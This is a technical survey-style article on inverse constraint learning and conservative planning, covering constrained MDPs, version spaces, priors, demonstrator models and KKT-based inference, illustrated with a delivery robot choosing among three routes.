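# Uncertainty over inferred constraints and conservative planning

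## Inferring prohibitions from behaviour and acting on them

Inverse constraint learning infers what is forbidden from demonstrations by people or machines that already respect the prohibitions. Each demonstration is a recorded trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. The subject belongs to robotics and to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to choose actions that earn reward. Researchers study it largely because people are bad at writing down their prohibitions. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example of a kitchen robot, which should not break the plates whether it is making toast or washing up. Its owner may never think to mention this. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, argue that users cannot practically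 program in every constraint a robot should obey across all its tasks.

Demonstrations usually don't fully determine what is prohibited, because several sets of prohibitions fit the same behaviour. An agent can assume that one of those sets is correct. It can also keep all the plausible sets, or a probability distribution over them, and look for a plan that is acceptable under most or all of them. The second approach is conservative planning under constraint uncertainty.

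### Constrained decision problems

The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which the mathematician Eitan Altman set out in a book of 1999. It starts from an ordinary Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$. A policy $\pi$ assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each available action. The constrained version adds cost functions $c_i(s,a)$, each with a limit $d_i$. In the standard formulation, which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) also uses, the agent has to solve

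$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d_i \ \text{ for every } i.$$

The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost stays within every limit. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less.

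Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call a constraint soft when its limit is above zero, so the policy may occasionally enter costly states provided the average cost stays within the limit. With a limit of zero the constraint is hard, and if costs are never negative, no run can incur any. The same soft limit can allow frequent short violations or rarer long ones. If each step in a forbidden area costs 1 and the limit is 0.05, then, ignoring discounting, a policy meets the limit if one run in twenty strays for a single step, and also if one run in two hundred strays for ten. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing the requirement, from limits on the expected total cost to conditions that must hold with probability 1 at every step.

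A constraint also differs from a penalty in the reward, even when both produce the same behaviour at first. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show this with two paths. The shorter path earns 10 but passes through a state that the experts avoid, so they take the longer path, which earns 9. A learner can explain their choice by forbidding the state or by adding a penalty of, say, 1.5 for entering it, which reduces the shorter path's reward to 8.5. If the longer path earns only 8 in a new task, the agent with the penalty takes the shorter path, while the agent with the prohibition still avoids the state. For a rule such as "do not hit pedestrians", people clearly want the second behaviour.

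### The inverse problem

In the forward problem, the constraint is known and the agent looks for a policy. In the inverse problem, the task is to infer the constraint from the reward, the demonstrations and either a model or a simulator of the environment. Researchers usually assume that the reward is known because otherwise, as Liu and colleagues point out, many pairs of reward and constraint would explain the same behaviour.

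The core inference comes from Chou and colleagues. If a demonstrator is both safe and optimal, then any trajectory that would have done the same job more efficiently within the known rules must break an unknown rule, because otherwise the demonstrator would have taken it. Chou and colleagues divide the space into cells and label each cell 0 for safe or 1 for unsafe. The labels along every demonstration must sum to 0, and the labels along every more efficient trajectory must sum to at least 1. The second condition is much weaker, because it shows that at least one cell on the trajectory is unsafe but not which one.

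A small example shows both what this inference yields and where it stops. A delivery robot has to carry parcels from a depot to a customer. It can take route X at a travel cost of 4, route Y at 6 or route Z at 10. (Travel cost is just reward with the sign reversed. It is separate from the constraint costs $c_i$ above.) Experienced couriers, who know the local rules, always take Y. So Y is allowed. X looks forbidden, because it is shorter and the couriers avoid it every time. Their behaviour carries no information about Z, since nobody who could use Y at 6 would have paid 10 for Z, whether or not the rules permit it. With Y settled, there are four candidate sets of prohibitions:

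- nothing forbidden
- X forbidden
- Z forbidden
- X and Z both forbidden

X looks forbidden only if we assume the couriers are competent. Chou and colleagues allow for demonstrators whose cost is up to $1+\delta$ times the optimum. Y costs one and a half times as much as X, so once $\delta$ reaches 0.5, X could be legal and the couriers merely inefficient.

The robot can now make two kinds of error. Over-restriction is treating something allowed as forbidden. If X is in fact legal, a robot that avoids it travels 2 extra units on every trip. Violation is doing something forbidden. The robot can avoid Z without losing anything while Y is open, but not on the day when roadworks close Y. The couriers' records don't show whether Z is forbidden, so on that day the robot may leave a parcel undelivered for no reason if it refuses Z, or drive through a forbidden place if it takes Z.

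### Learning a single constraint

Most methods in the field return a point estimate of the constraint. The classic example is the procedure of Anwar, Malik and colleagues, which alternates between two steps. First it trains a policy to maximise reward under the current constraint. Then it updates a neural network classifier, raising the score of states and actions in the demonstrations and lowering the score of those that the policy visits but the experts do not. The updated classifier becomes the next constraint, and the steps repeat until the policy behaves like the experts. An extra term in the objective favours permitting states and actions, so that the classifier forbids only what it must to explain the data. The paper illustrates the idea with two bridges. The shorter one has a lion on it, but the simulator does not include the lion. The first policy crosses the shorter bridge, the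 expert takes the longer one, and the classifier learns to forbid the shorter bridge.

Kim and colleagues describe the same alternation as a zero-sum game. A policy player seeks reward under the current constraint, and a constraint player picks, from a given class, the constraint that penalises the learner most heavily relative to the expert. An earlier method, from Scobee and Sastry's *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), works on small grids and adds one prohibition at a time. Each time, it chooses the prohibition that rules out the largest share of the behaviour expected from a reward-seeking agent, without ruling out any demonstration. In 2021, Anwar, Malik and colleagues extended constraint inference to continuous, high-dimensional problems such as simulated walking robots, without needing a known model of the environment.

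On the three routes, a procedure of this kind would first send the robot along X, find that the couriers never go there, and forbid X. The next policy takes Y, which matches the couriers, so learning stops with X forbidden and Z permitted. A learner that forbids everything the couriers did not do would forbid both X and Z. Both results reproduce the demonstrations perfectly, and they differ only because the two learners treat routes the couriers never took differently.

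The same ambiguity arises in larger problems. Liu and colleagues draw three quite different forbidden regions in one grid, each of which fully explains the same expert path. Kim and colleagues note that if two constraints differ only on states the expert never visits, it is unclear how to choose between them. Choosing the constraint that best fits the data does not help either. Scobee and Sastry show that if the learner may consider any constraint, the most likely one always forbids every state and action absent from the demonstrations. They avoid this by adding prohibitions one at a time and stopping when another would improve the fit by less than a set threshold. In their grid world, lower thresholds produced more false prohibitions, while more demonstrations produced fewer.

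Their grid world also contains an example of route Z. The true rules forbade moving diagonally up and to the left. The algorithm never detected this prohibition because the demonstrators were travelling from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right and had no use for that move anyway. Missing the rule does no harm on the original task, but an agent that later has to travel towards the upper left would break it without any warning.

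Over-restriction is harder to notice because it does not show up in a record of violations. Anwar, Malik and colleagues used their own method and two simpler baselines to learn constraints from a simulated four-legged robot. They then transferred the constraints to two other agents, a simple point robot and a copy of the first robot with two legs disabled. The agents that used the baselines' constraints committed no violations, but they received less reward than an agent trained with no constraint, even though the test ended that agent's run as soon as it broke a rule. The baselines' constraints forbade so much that little reward was left to obtain.

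### Why planners find the gaps

A fairly accurate estimate of the constraints, with few errors in either direction, is not enough to keep a planner from violating them. The planner searches for high reward rather than sampling at random from the actions on which accuracy was measured, so it tends to find shortcuts that the estimate wrongly permits.

Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, measured how large this effect can be. On two engineering problems, a chemical reactor and a chemical plant, they added a safety margin to the learned constraint, sized to make it at least as strict as the true one at about 90 per cent of random points. At the points the optimiser chose, the margin was sufficient in as few as 17 per cent of cases. In almost every run, it was sufficient more often at random points equally near the boundary,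 by 12 to 70 percentage points, so closeness to the boundary does not explain the shortfall.

In their proof that a margin of this kind can fail completely, a decision is a point $(u,v)$ with both coordinates between 0 and 1, and the true rule is $u+v\le 1$. The learned rule overlooks $u$ and, with a margin of 0.9, permits any point with $v\le 0.1$. The margin makes up for the missing $u$ wherever $u\le 0.9$, which is 90 per cent of the square. An optimiser that maximises $v$ and also favours large $u$ always chooses $(1,\,0.1)$, where $u+v=1.1$. One that maximises $v$ but favours small $u$ always chooses $(0,\,0.1)$, which is safe. The learned rule is equally accurate at random points in both cases, but the rate of violation is 100 per cent in the first and zero in the second.

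Thind and colleagues learned their constraints from simulator data rather than demonstrations, but the square applies wherever the rule came from. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) provide direct evidence for demonstrations in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. They tested planners in four simulated mazes with hidden forbidden areas. With a constraint learned by ICSDICE, a 2024 method that uses expert demonstrations together with possibly unsafe recordings, the planner spent 14 to 21 per cent of its time steps in forbidden areas. A planner that knew the true constraint spent 0 to 6 per cent there, and only because its steering clipped corners. In all four mazes, the planner with the learned constraint also collected more reward than the one that knew the true constraint, as one would expect if it was cutting through places where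 the estimate was too lenient.

Better estimation reduces the problem. Zhang and colleagues' own method uses a learned model of the environment to generate variations on the demonstrations that would have earned more reward, and treats these as evidence that they contain something forbidden. This cut violations to between 4 and 9 per cent, a large improvement but still a high rate for a rule that should never be broken. In every maze, the planner's average reward also remained slightly above that of the fully informed planner.

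One problem with a point estimate is that the planner can't use it to distinguish route Y from route Z. It marks both as permitted, Y because couriers drive it every day and Z because nobody has ever tried it.

### The steps of the task

Keeping that distinction takes more work. The designer first chooses the candidate constraints and a model of how demonstrations arise from reward and rules. The learner then computes which candidates fit every demonstration (the version space) or how probable each one is (the posterior). For states that no demonstration entered, the designer can either forbid only what is needed to explain the demonstrations (the minimal set) or permit only what they prove safe (the tightest rule). The designer then chooses a decision rule for cases where the candidates disagree, and the planner computes a plan that follows it. If the plan is too conservative to be useful,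 the agent can ask, explore or observe to narrow down the candidates. The remaining tasks are to establish how many demonstrations are enough and what they guarantee, and to check whether the initial assumptions were true.

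## Choosing the candidate constraints, the prior and the model of the demonstrator

Before looking at any demonstration, the designer chooses which constraints the learner can consider (the hypothesis class), how plausible each one is initially (the prior), and how someone who respects a given constraint behaves (the demonstrator model). The robot's belief about route Z, which no courier ever took, depends almost entirely on these choices.

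### Representing the constraints

The most literal representation is a grid of allowed and forbidden cells, as in the 2018 method of Chou and colleagues. A grid with $G$ cells has $2^G$ candidates, so even a five-by-five grid has more than 33 million. The grid can describe any shape at its resolution, and because the number of candidates is finite, the learner can in principle establish exactly what remains uncertain. However, nothing learned about one cell carries over to its neighbours. Chou and colleagues prove that if a robot moves at most $\Delta x$ per time step, demonstrations can prove a state forbidden only if it lies within $\Delta x$ of the edge of the forbidden region, so states deeper inside stay undetermined. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement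 Learning*, reduce the effect of this growth by inferring constraints in parts of the domain and then combining them.

Assuming a shape for the forbidden region lets the learner infer its interior from points known to be forbidden. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) represents constraints as unions of boxes with unknown corners. If there is a single forbidden box and two points lie in it, everything in the smaller box that they span is forbidden too. The assumption can also prove points safe. If an allowed point lies in the box spanned by a forbidden point and a third point, the third point must be allowed, because a forbidden box containing both of them would also contain the allowed point. With the box assumption, seven demonstrations were enough to recover almost exactly a six-dimensional box of permitted positions and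 orientations for a robot arm.

These inferences are reliable only if the learner has enough boxes. One obstacle in the 2019 experiments was U-shaped and needed three. After two demonstrations, the method was still using two boxes because they fitted the data, and it wrongly classified some allowed ground as forbidden. Using too many boxes never causes such errors, but it reduces what the learner can prove. The data cannot establish an upper limit on the number of boxes, since there may always be another obstacle that no demonstrator had reason to go near. A solver can check exactly whether all consistent arrangements of boxes agree about a point, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of boxes.

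A third option makes the cost a weighted sum of known features, $c(s,a)=w^\top\phi(s,a)$, where $\phi$ lists the features and $w$ their penalties. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) uses the states, actions and colours of a grid world as features. A penalty learned for blue cells then applies to every blue cell, including those in other grids. The learner cannot express a prohibition that depends on a feature missing from the list. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the linear form to text, treating each next token as an action and harmful behaviour as a violation. The learner usually has to approximate the uncertainty about the weights by sampling. For example, *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024) samples both whether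 each feature is a constraint and how large its penalty is.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, usually smooth ones, and it can represent a constraint without boxes or a list of features. *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Wang and Berenson, 2021) uses one to model a function that is positive where states are forbidden and at most zero elsewhere. The paper uses optimality conditions to find where the demonstrations touch the constraint boundary and which way the boundary faces there. The Gaussian process then gives a normal distribution for the function's value at any point, in closed form. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) also draws several complete functions from the Gaussian process to show which constraint shapes are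 still consistent with the data.

The 2021 experiments compared the Gaussian process with unions of boxes. On a tree-shaped obstacle, the Gaussian process's mean estimate wrongly allowed 0.6 per cent of states, against 15 per cent for a union of six boxes. On an obstacle made of two boxes, the box method made no errors, while the Gaussian process wrongly allowed 3.2 per cent. Adding a safety margin of one standard deviation reduced that figure to 0.5 per cent, but raised the rate of wrongly forbidden states from 1.6 to 81 per cent, because the uncertainty is large far from the demonstrations. The mean estimate also left the obstacles hollow, since no demonstration can go inside one. The closed-form uncertainty is accurate only to the extent that the true constraint is a typical draw from the process, and Zhang and colleagues note that Gaussian processes scale poorly with the amount of data.

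Neural networks can represent constraints of nearly any shape in many dimensions, but they normally give a single estimate without an exact measure of uncertainty. Their behaviour away from the data depends on how they were trained. The network that Chou and colleagues used as a baseline in 2021 wrongly marked between 11 and 53 per cent of states as allowed and almost none as forbidden. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) trained a network to separate the expert's states from those of a simulated policy, and it marked areas far from the demonstrations as forbidden.

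All these representations apply to one state or action at a time, but some rules concern order. A courier who has carried paint may have to clean the van before loading food. Temporal logic expresses such rules with operators like "always", "eventually" and "until". A map of forbidden places can express them only if the designer adds the relevant history to the state. Liu and colleagues point out that constraints on whole trajectories can express more than a sum of per-step costs. A temporal logic formula also applies in places nobody has visited. A learner can list every formula up to a given length and so compute its uncertainty exactly, but the list grows exponentially with that length.

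### The prior

By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a constraint $C$ given the demonstrations $D$ is proportional to $P(D\mid C)\,P(C)$. Suppose the couriers always take the cheapest route that the rules allow. Their records have probability 1 under any constraint that forbids X and permits Y, whether or not it also forbids Z. The probability that Z is forbidden is therefore the same after the demonstrations as before, and more records of the same kind would not change it. It stays at 50 per cent if all four candidates start out equally likely, at 10 per cent if the designer assumes that each route is independently forbidden with probability 10 per cent, and at 80 per cent if the designer knows that streets like Z are usually closed to vans. The prior hardly matters for X, because any prior that allows for X being forbidden leads to certainty that it is.

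Scobee and Sastry's method assumes a uniform prior over constraint sets, as Anwar and colleagues make explicit. On a grid, this means that each cell is forbidden with probability one half. On a five-by-five grid, the prior probability that fewer than five cells are forbidden is below 1 in 2,000. A sparse prior, which favours few prohibitions, is more realistic for most environments and leaves the agent free to act. It is also such an agent's only reason for using Z.

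An informed prior uses knowledge from outside the demonstrations. Chou and colleagues rank the candidates by an "energy" function, which can encode that forbidden cells tend to be next to one another or that certain areas are unlikely to be unsafe. When they added a preference for neighbouring cells to share a label, their program recovered a U-shaped obstacle without error. But the result no longer has a guarantee, because it depends partly on that preference.

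Sometimes the prior is implicit in the learning procedure. The method in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) aims to assign high values to demonstrated actions and lower values to all others, which amounts to assuming that unfamiliar actions are suspect. Relying on the likelihood alone does not solve the problem, as Scobee and Sastry's procedure showed when it missed the diagonal rule. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021) extended their procedure to random transitions, and the extended version likewise missed the true prohibitions outside the demonstrated area and instead forbade something on that area's edge.

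### The model of the demonstrator

The weakest assumption is only that the demonstrators are safe. The learner can then conclude only that Y is allowed, so all four candidates remain, but it doesn't need to know what the couriers were trying to achieve. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) shows that this assumption can still be useful when costs are linear in known features. If two policies each stay within the limits on expected cost, so does any random mixture of them, and the agent can look for the mixture that works best for its own task. In grid worlds with limits on visits to certain cells, this method always returned safe policies, though it sometimes had to fall back on a default. Methods that inferred a reward often returned policies that broke the limits.

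Assuming that demonstrators are optimal rules out many more candidate constraints than assuming only that they are safe. Chou and colleagues counted the candidates left on a five-by-five grid after four demonstrations. There were 256 if the demonstrators were only assumed to be safe, and 3 if they were also assumed to take the shortest safe path. Those three could not be told apart, because no task had a shorter path that crossed just one of the two cells still in doubt.

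People often find a good path without comparing it with every alternative. A model of local optimality therefore assumes only that no small change would have improved the path. X is a different route rather than a small change to Y, so a learner using this model leaves open whether X and Z are forbidden. But if the couriers on Y go around the corner of a square when cutting across would be shorter, the learner infers that the corner marks a boundary. It learns nothing where the boundary runs straight alongside the path, because couriers heading that way would gain nothing by crossing it.

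The third model, noisy optimality, allows for mistakes of any size but makes costly ones rare. In a deterministic environment, the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ with return (total reward) $R(\tau)$ is

$$P(\tau\mid C)=\frac{\exp(\beta R(\tau))}{\sum_{\tau'\ \text{allowed by}\ C}\exp(\beta R(\tau'))}$$

if $C$ allows $\tau$, and zero otherwise. This is the Boltzmann or maximum-entropy model. At $\beta=0$ the demonstrator picks among the allowed trajectories at random, and as $\beta$ grows the choice approaches perfect optimality. Liu and colleagues defend it as a model of bounded rationality. Where the environment itself is random, researchers use a version that applies the same idea to each action in turn.

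The return on each of the three routes is minus its travel cost. With $\beta=1$, a courier would choose Y on only about 12 per cent of trips if X were allowed. Under a uniform prior over the four candidates, one trip along Y therefore raises the probability that X is forbidden from 50 to 89 per cent, and three trips raise it to 99.8 per cent. The trips also provide some evidence about Z. If X were forbidden and Z allowed, a courier would take Z on about 1.8 per cent of trips, so a hundred trips without Z raise the probability that it is forbidden from 50 to 86 per cent. At $\beta=3$, a courier would take Z so rarely that the same hundred trips leave the probability at 50 per cent. A designer who assumes the couriers are more careless than they are will therefore treat their avoidance of Z's higher travel cost as evidence that Z is forbidden.

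Conversely, a single recorded trip along Z would prove that Z is allowed, which is a problem if couriers occasionally break the rules. Glazier and colleagues avoid this by subtracting a penalty from the return, which makes breaking a rule unlikely instead of impossible.

### What the learner recovers

Even with these choices made, the learned constraint may not be the rule that the demonstrators had in mind. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, distinguish the failure set from the backward reachable tube. The failure set contains the states where failure has already happened, such as a car touching a tree. The backward reachable tube also contains every state from which failure is unavoidable, such as a car driving at full speed towards a tree one metre away.

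They argue that an expert who never fails never enters the tube, because every path from there leads to failure. Conversely, anyone who avoids the tube avoids failure, because the tube contains the failure set. Forbidding the tube and forbidding the failure set therefore give the same optimal policies, so we cannot tell from safe demonstrations which constraint the expert follows. The same is true of forbidding any set that contains the failure set and lies within the tube.

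A second step shows why the usual alternation between policy and classifier recovers the tube. The first policy is unconstrained and is assumed to visit every state with nonzero probability. The ideal classifier then gives each state the score $\log(\rho_{\text{learner}}/\rho_{\text{expert}})$, where $\rho$ is how often the learner or the expert visits the state. The score is infinite exactly at the states the expert never visits, and these states are the tube if the expert visits every state outside it at least occasionally. This coverage assumption is strong. Where it fails, the same score also rules out safe states that the expert had no reason to visit, as happened far from the demonstrations in Yang and Sibai's experiment.

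Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle while wind pushed it. They compared an agile version, which could change speed and direction quickly, with a sluggish one. If the sluggish car drove straight at the obstacle with the strongest wind behind it, it could not stop even at full braking. They computed both cars' tubes numerically and ran the algorithm of Kim and colleagues on demonstrations from about 200 tasks. The constraint learned for the agile car resembled the obstacle itself, while the one for the sluggish car was larger and resembled that car's tube. The match was approximate, which Qadri and colleagues attribute to limited coverage.

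Yang and Sibai found the same pattern. For a robot that can stop instantly, the tube and the failure set coincide. For an inverted pendulum, the learned constraint included most of the states that lead to failure later. The approximation was poorer for a simulated quadrotor, a harder system. The quadrotor crashed in 17 per cent of runs with a safety filter trained on the learned labels, or 9 per cent with a slower training procedure, compared with 1.5 per cent with a filter trained on the true labels.

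The difference matters when the constraint is transferred to another robot. Suppose the couriers drive heavy lorries and avoid X because it slopes steeply down to a barrier and a lorry could not stop in time. A light robot that learns from them will avoid the whole slope, although only the barrier is dangerous to it. If the demonstrator is agile and the new robot is sluggish, the learned constraint is close to the failure set. The new robot then loses nothing, provided it plans far enough ahead with a correct model of its own braking. If it only checks whether its next state is allowed, it can reach a point from which it can no longer stop in time. If the demonstrator is only moderately agile, the constraint tends to be too restrictive for a sluggish robot, because the new robot keeps its own stopping distance from a region that already includes the demonstrator's.

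Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint from each of several robots and forbidding only what all of them avoid, but they have not tested this. Keeping every candidate consistent with the demonstrations also helps, because the learner will not treat the rest of the tube as proven forbidden as long as the hypothesis class contains the true failure set.

### The options compared

| Choice | Option | In its favour | Against it |
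|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Grid cells | Any shape at the given resolution; exact uncertainty | No inference from one cell to the next; too many cells in high dimensions |
| | Unions of boxes | Conclusions about unvisited states; exact uncertainty | Errors with too few boxes; slow with many |
| | Linear in known features | Carries over to new environments | Misses rules that depend on unlisted features; uncertainty usually approximate |
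| | Gaussian process | Flexible shape; uncertainty in closed form | Very restrictive far from the data once a margin is added |
| | Neural network | Many dimensions | No exact uncertainty; unpredictable away from the data |
| | Temporal-logic formula | Rules about order | Number of candidates grows exponentially with length |
| Prior | Uniform | Simple to state | Expects half of all grid cells to be forbidden |
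| | Sparse | Leaves the agent free to act | Permits Z without evidence |
| | Informed | Uses knowledge from outside the data | Only as good as that knowledge |
| Demonstrator | Merely safe | Needs no reward | X and Z both stay open |
| | Locally optimal | Tolerates overlooked routes | Finds boundaries only beside the path; X and Z stay open |
| | Noisily optimal | Tolerates mistakes; X almost certainly forbidden | Conclusion about Z depends on $\beta$ and the prior |

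## Finding every constraint that fits the demonstrations

Once the designer has fixed the hypothesis class and the demonstrator model, the learner can find every candidate that fits the demonstrations without having to choose among them. In *Version Spaces*, Mitchell (1977) proposed this approach for learning rules from examples. The learner begins with every rule it can express and deletes those that conflict with each new example. The remaining rules form the version space. Mitchell applied this approach to Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules of chemical spectroscopy.

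In constraint learning, the candidates are sets of prohibitions and the examples are demonstrations. On the three delivery routes, the couriers' trips along Y rule out every candidate that forbids Y, which leaves four. If the couriers are exactly optimal, their trips also rule out the two that permit X. The remaining candidates are {X}, which forbids only X, and {X, Z}, which forbids both X and Z. Further trips along Y cannot eliminate either.

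### Evidence from visited states and cheaper trajectories

If the demonstrators are safe and optimal, every state they visit is allowed, and every trajectory that obeys the known rules and achieves the objective better than the demonstration contains at least one forbidden state. Chou and colleagues showed in 2018 that such a trajectory may rule out few candidate constraints. If it crosses five grid cells of unknown status, it rules out only the candidates that permit all five, which is one in 32. If it crosses a single unknown cell, it rules out half.

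They therefore hold most of the demonstration fixed and use hit-and-run sampling to find lower-cost trajectories that differ from it only in a short stretch. Starting from one lower-cost trajectory, the program picks a random direction in the space of trajectories, moves a random distance without leaving the lower-cost set, and repeats. Their five-by-five grid was small enough to list every shorter path, and most of the reduction to three candidates came early. The first demonstration left 262,144 candidates when they used only the visited cells and 11,648 when they also used the shorter paths, and the second demonstration left 48.

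### The optimality conditions

Sampling is hard for systems with complicated dynamics, because most random changes to the controls stop the system from reaching its goal. In *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) replaced the samples with equations called the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which a locally optimal solution of a constrained problem satisfies under mild technical assumptions.

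Suppose the demonstrator chooses a trajectory $\tau$ to minimise a cost $J(\tau)$. The known requirements are equations $h(\tau)=0$, such as the laws of motion and the start and goal, and limits $k(\tau)\le 0$, such as the strength of the motors. The unknown constraint is $g(\tau,\theta)\le 0$, where $\theta$ lists its parameters, for example the edges of a forbidden box. A value of $\theta$ is consistent with the demonstration if there are numbers $\lambda$, $\mu$ and $\nu$, called multipliers, that satisfy

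$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{primal feasibility:}\quad & g(\tau,\theta)\le 0\\
\text{dual feasibility:}\quad & \lambda\ge 0,\quad \mu\ge 0\\
\text{complementary slackness:}\quad & \lambda_i\,g_i(\tau,\theta)=0,\quad \mu_j\,k_j(\tau)=0\quad\text{for all } i,j\\
\text{stationarity:}\quad & \nabla J(\tau)+\lambda^\top\nabla g(\tau,\theta)+\mu^\top\nabla k(\tau)+\nu^\top\nabla h(\tau)=0
\end{aligned}
$$

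A multiplier measures how hard a constraint pushes against the demonstrator's wish to lower the cost.

- Primal feasibility means that the demonstration obeys the constraint.
- Dual feasibility means that a constraint can push the demonstrator only away from the forbidden side.
- Complementary slackness means that a constraint can push only where the trajectory touches its boundary.
- Stationarity means that these pushes exactly balance the pull of the cost, so no small permitted change would improve the trajectory.

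For example, a courier wants to park close to a customer at the 10-metre mark of a street. The cost of parking at $x$ is $(x-10)^2$, and an unknown rule forbids parking beyond $\theta$. The courier parks at 7. The gradient of the cost there is $-6$, so stationarity requires $\lambda=6$. Because $\lambda$ is not zero, complementary slackness puts the van at the limit, so $\theta=7$. If the customer were at the 7-metre mark instead, the courier would still park at 7, but the gradient and $\lambda$ would both be zero, and the learner could conclude only that $\theta\ge 7$. A demonstration therefore locates a boundary precisely only where the boundary prevented the demonstrator from reducing the cost further. Qiu and colleagues train their Gaussian process on these points.

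The KKT method needs equations for the system's motion, whereas sampling needs only a simulator. Zhang and colleagues use a learned model instead, but they fit one neural network rather than finding a version space.

Local optimality is also a weaker assumption than global optimality, so it eliminates fewer candidates. Chou and colleagues prove that every state that is provably forbidden under local optimality is also provably forbidden under global optimality with a complete set of trajectories that outperform the demonstrations. In one example, two paths bend around a box-shaped obstacle. Under global optimality, the forbidden box must contain points from the shorter paths, so a solid area is provably forbidden. A wall of zero thickness that touches both bends would explain the paths equally well under local optimality, so the learner cannot prove that any area is forbidden.

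In practice a sampler finds only some of the trajectories that improve on the demonstration, and the ranking of the two methods can reverse. Chou and colleagues tested both on a robot bartender with 15 unknown parameters, including the edges of the bar and the space to leave around a customer. The KKT method recovered the permitted and forbidden regions completely, but the sampling method did not learn that the bar top and the cabinet were obstacles.

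### States on which all the candidates agree

Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the version space, here the set of all $\theta$ that satisfy the conditions for every demonstration. A state $s$ is guaranteed-safe if every candidate in $\mathcal{F}$ permits it, and guaranteed-unsafe if every candidate forbids it:

$$
\mathcal{G}_{\text{safe}}=\bigcap_{\theta\in\mathcal{F}}\{s: g(s,\theta)\le 0\},\qquad
\mathcal{G}_{\text{unsafe}}=\bigcap_{\theta\in\mathcal{F}}\{s: g(s,\theta)>0\}.
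$$

All other states are undetermined. On the delivery routes, Y is guaranteed-safe, X is guaranteed-unsafe and Z is undetermined.

If the hypothesis class contains the true constraint $\theta^*$ and the demonstrators satisfy the conditions under it, then no demonstration eliminates $\theta^*$. Anything that holds under every remaining candidate therefore holds under $\theta^*$, so the two guaranteed sets are correct. Keeping extra candidates preserves the guarantee and can only shrink these sets, but losing $\theta^*$ can make both wrong. Chou and colleagues rely on this when the parameters also affect the slope of the boundary, where they replace the exact program with an easier one that admits some additional candidates.

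A learner can classify a state without listing the version space. It first asks a solver for a consistent $\theta$ that forbids the state. If none exists, the state is guaranteed-safe. Otherwise, the learner asks for a consistent $\theta$ that permits the state. If none exists, the state is guaranteed-unsafe. If both tests have solutions, the state is undetermined. On a grid, Chou and colleagues find the guaranteed-unsafe cells by running one such test for each cell that no demonstration visited.

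### Extracting the whole version space

Testing states one at a time does not show how the undetermined ones are related. Two states may both be undetermined even though no candidate forbids both, so at least one of them is open. A planner needs this information when the guaranteed-safe region is too small or too fragmented to contain a route to the goal. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) therefore computes the version space itself.

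They assume that the forbidden region is a union of boxes aligned with the axes, so that $\theta$ lists the positions of the boxes' edges. Their algorithm then works in the space of parameters, where each point is one complete candidate constraint:

1. Find the largest box of parameters in which every point is consistent with all the demonstrations.
2. Record this box and remove it from the search.
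3. Repeat until no consistent parameters are left. The recorded boxes together are the version space.

For example, a restricted zone starts at the south-west corner of a district 10 kilometres square and extends an unknown distance of $a$ kilometres east and $b$ kilometres north. A courier has delivered to a customer 4 kilometres east and 6 kilometres north of that corner. The zone can't contain the customer's address, so either $a\le 4$ or $b\le 6$. The consistent pairs $(a,b)$ form an L-shape. The largest box in it contains all pairs with $b\le 6$ and has an area of 60. Removing it leaves the pairs with $a\le 4$ and $b>6$, which have an area of 16. The algorithm removes those in the second round and stops in the third. None of these zones includes the part of the district at least 4 kilometres east and 6 kilometres north of the corner, so that whole area is guaranteed-safe after a single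 delivery.

The difficult step is finding the largest box, because the conditions must hold at infinitely many points. Chou and colleagues describe the box by its centre $\theta$ and its half-widths $s$. Each point in it is then $\theta+s\odot u$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and every entry of $u$ lies between $-1$ and 1. A linear condition $a^\top(\theta+s\odot u)\le b$ holds for all such $u$ exactly when

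$$a^\top\theta+\sum_i|a_i|\,s_i\le b.$$

This technique from robust optimisation replaces infinitely many conditions with one. (Here $a$ and $b$ are the coefficients of any linear condition, not the dimensions of the zone.) If the zone must extend at most 6 kilometres north, the single condition is that its centre plus its half-width may not exceed 6.

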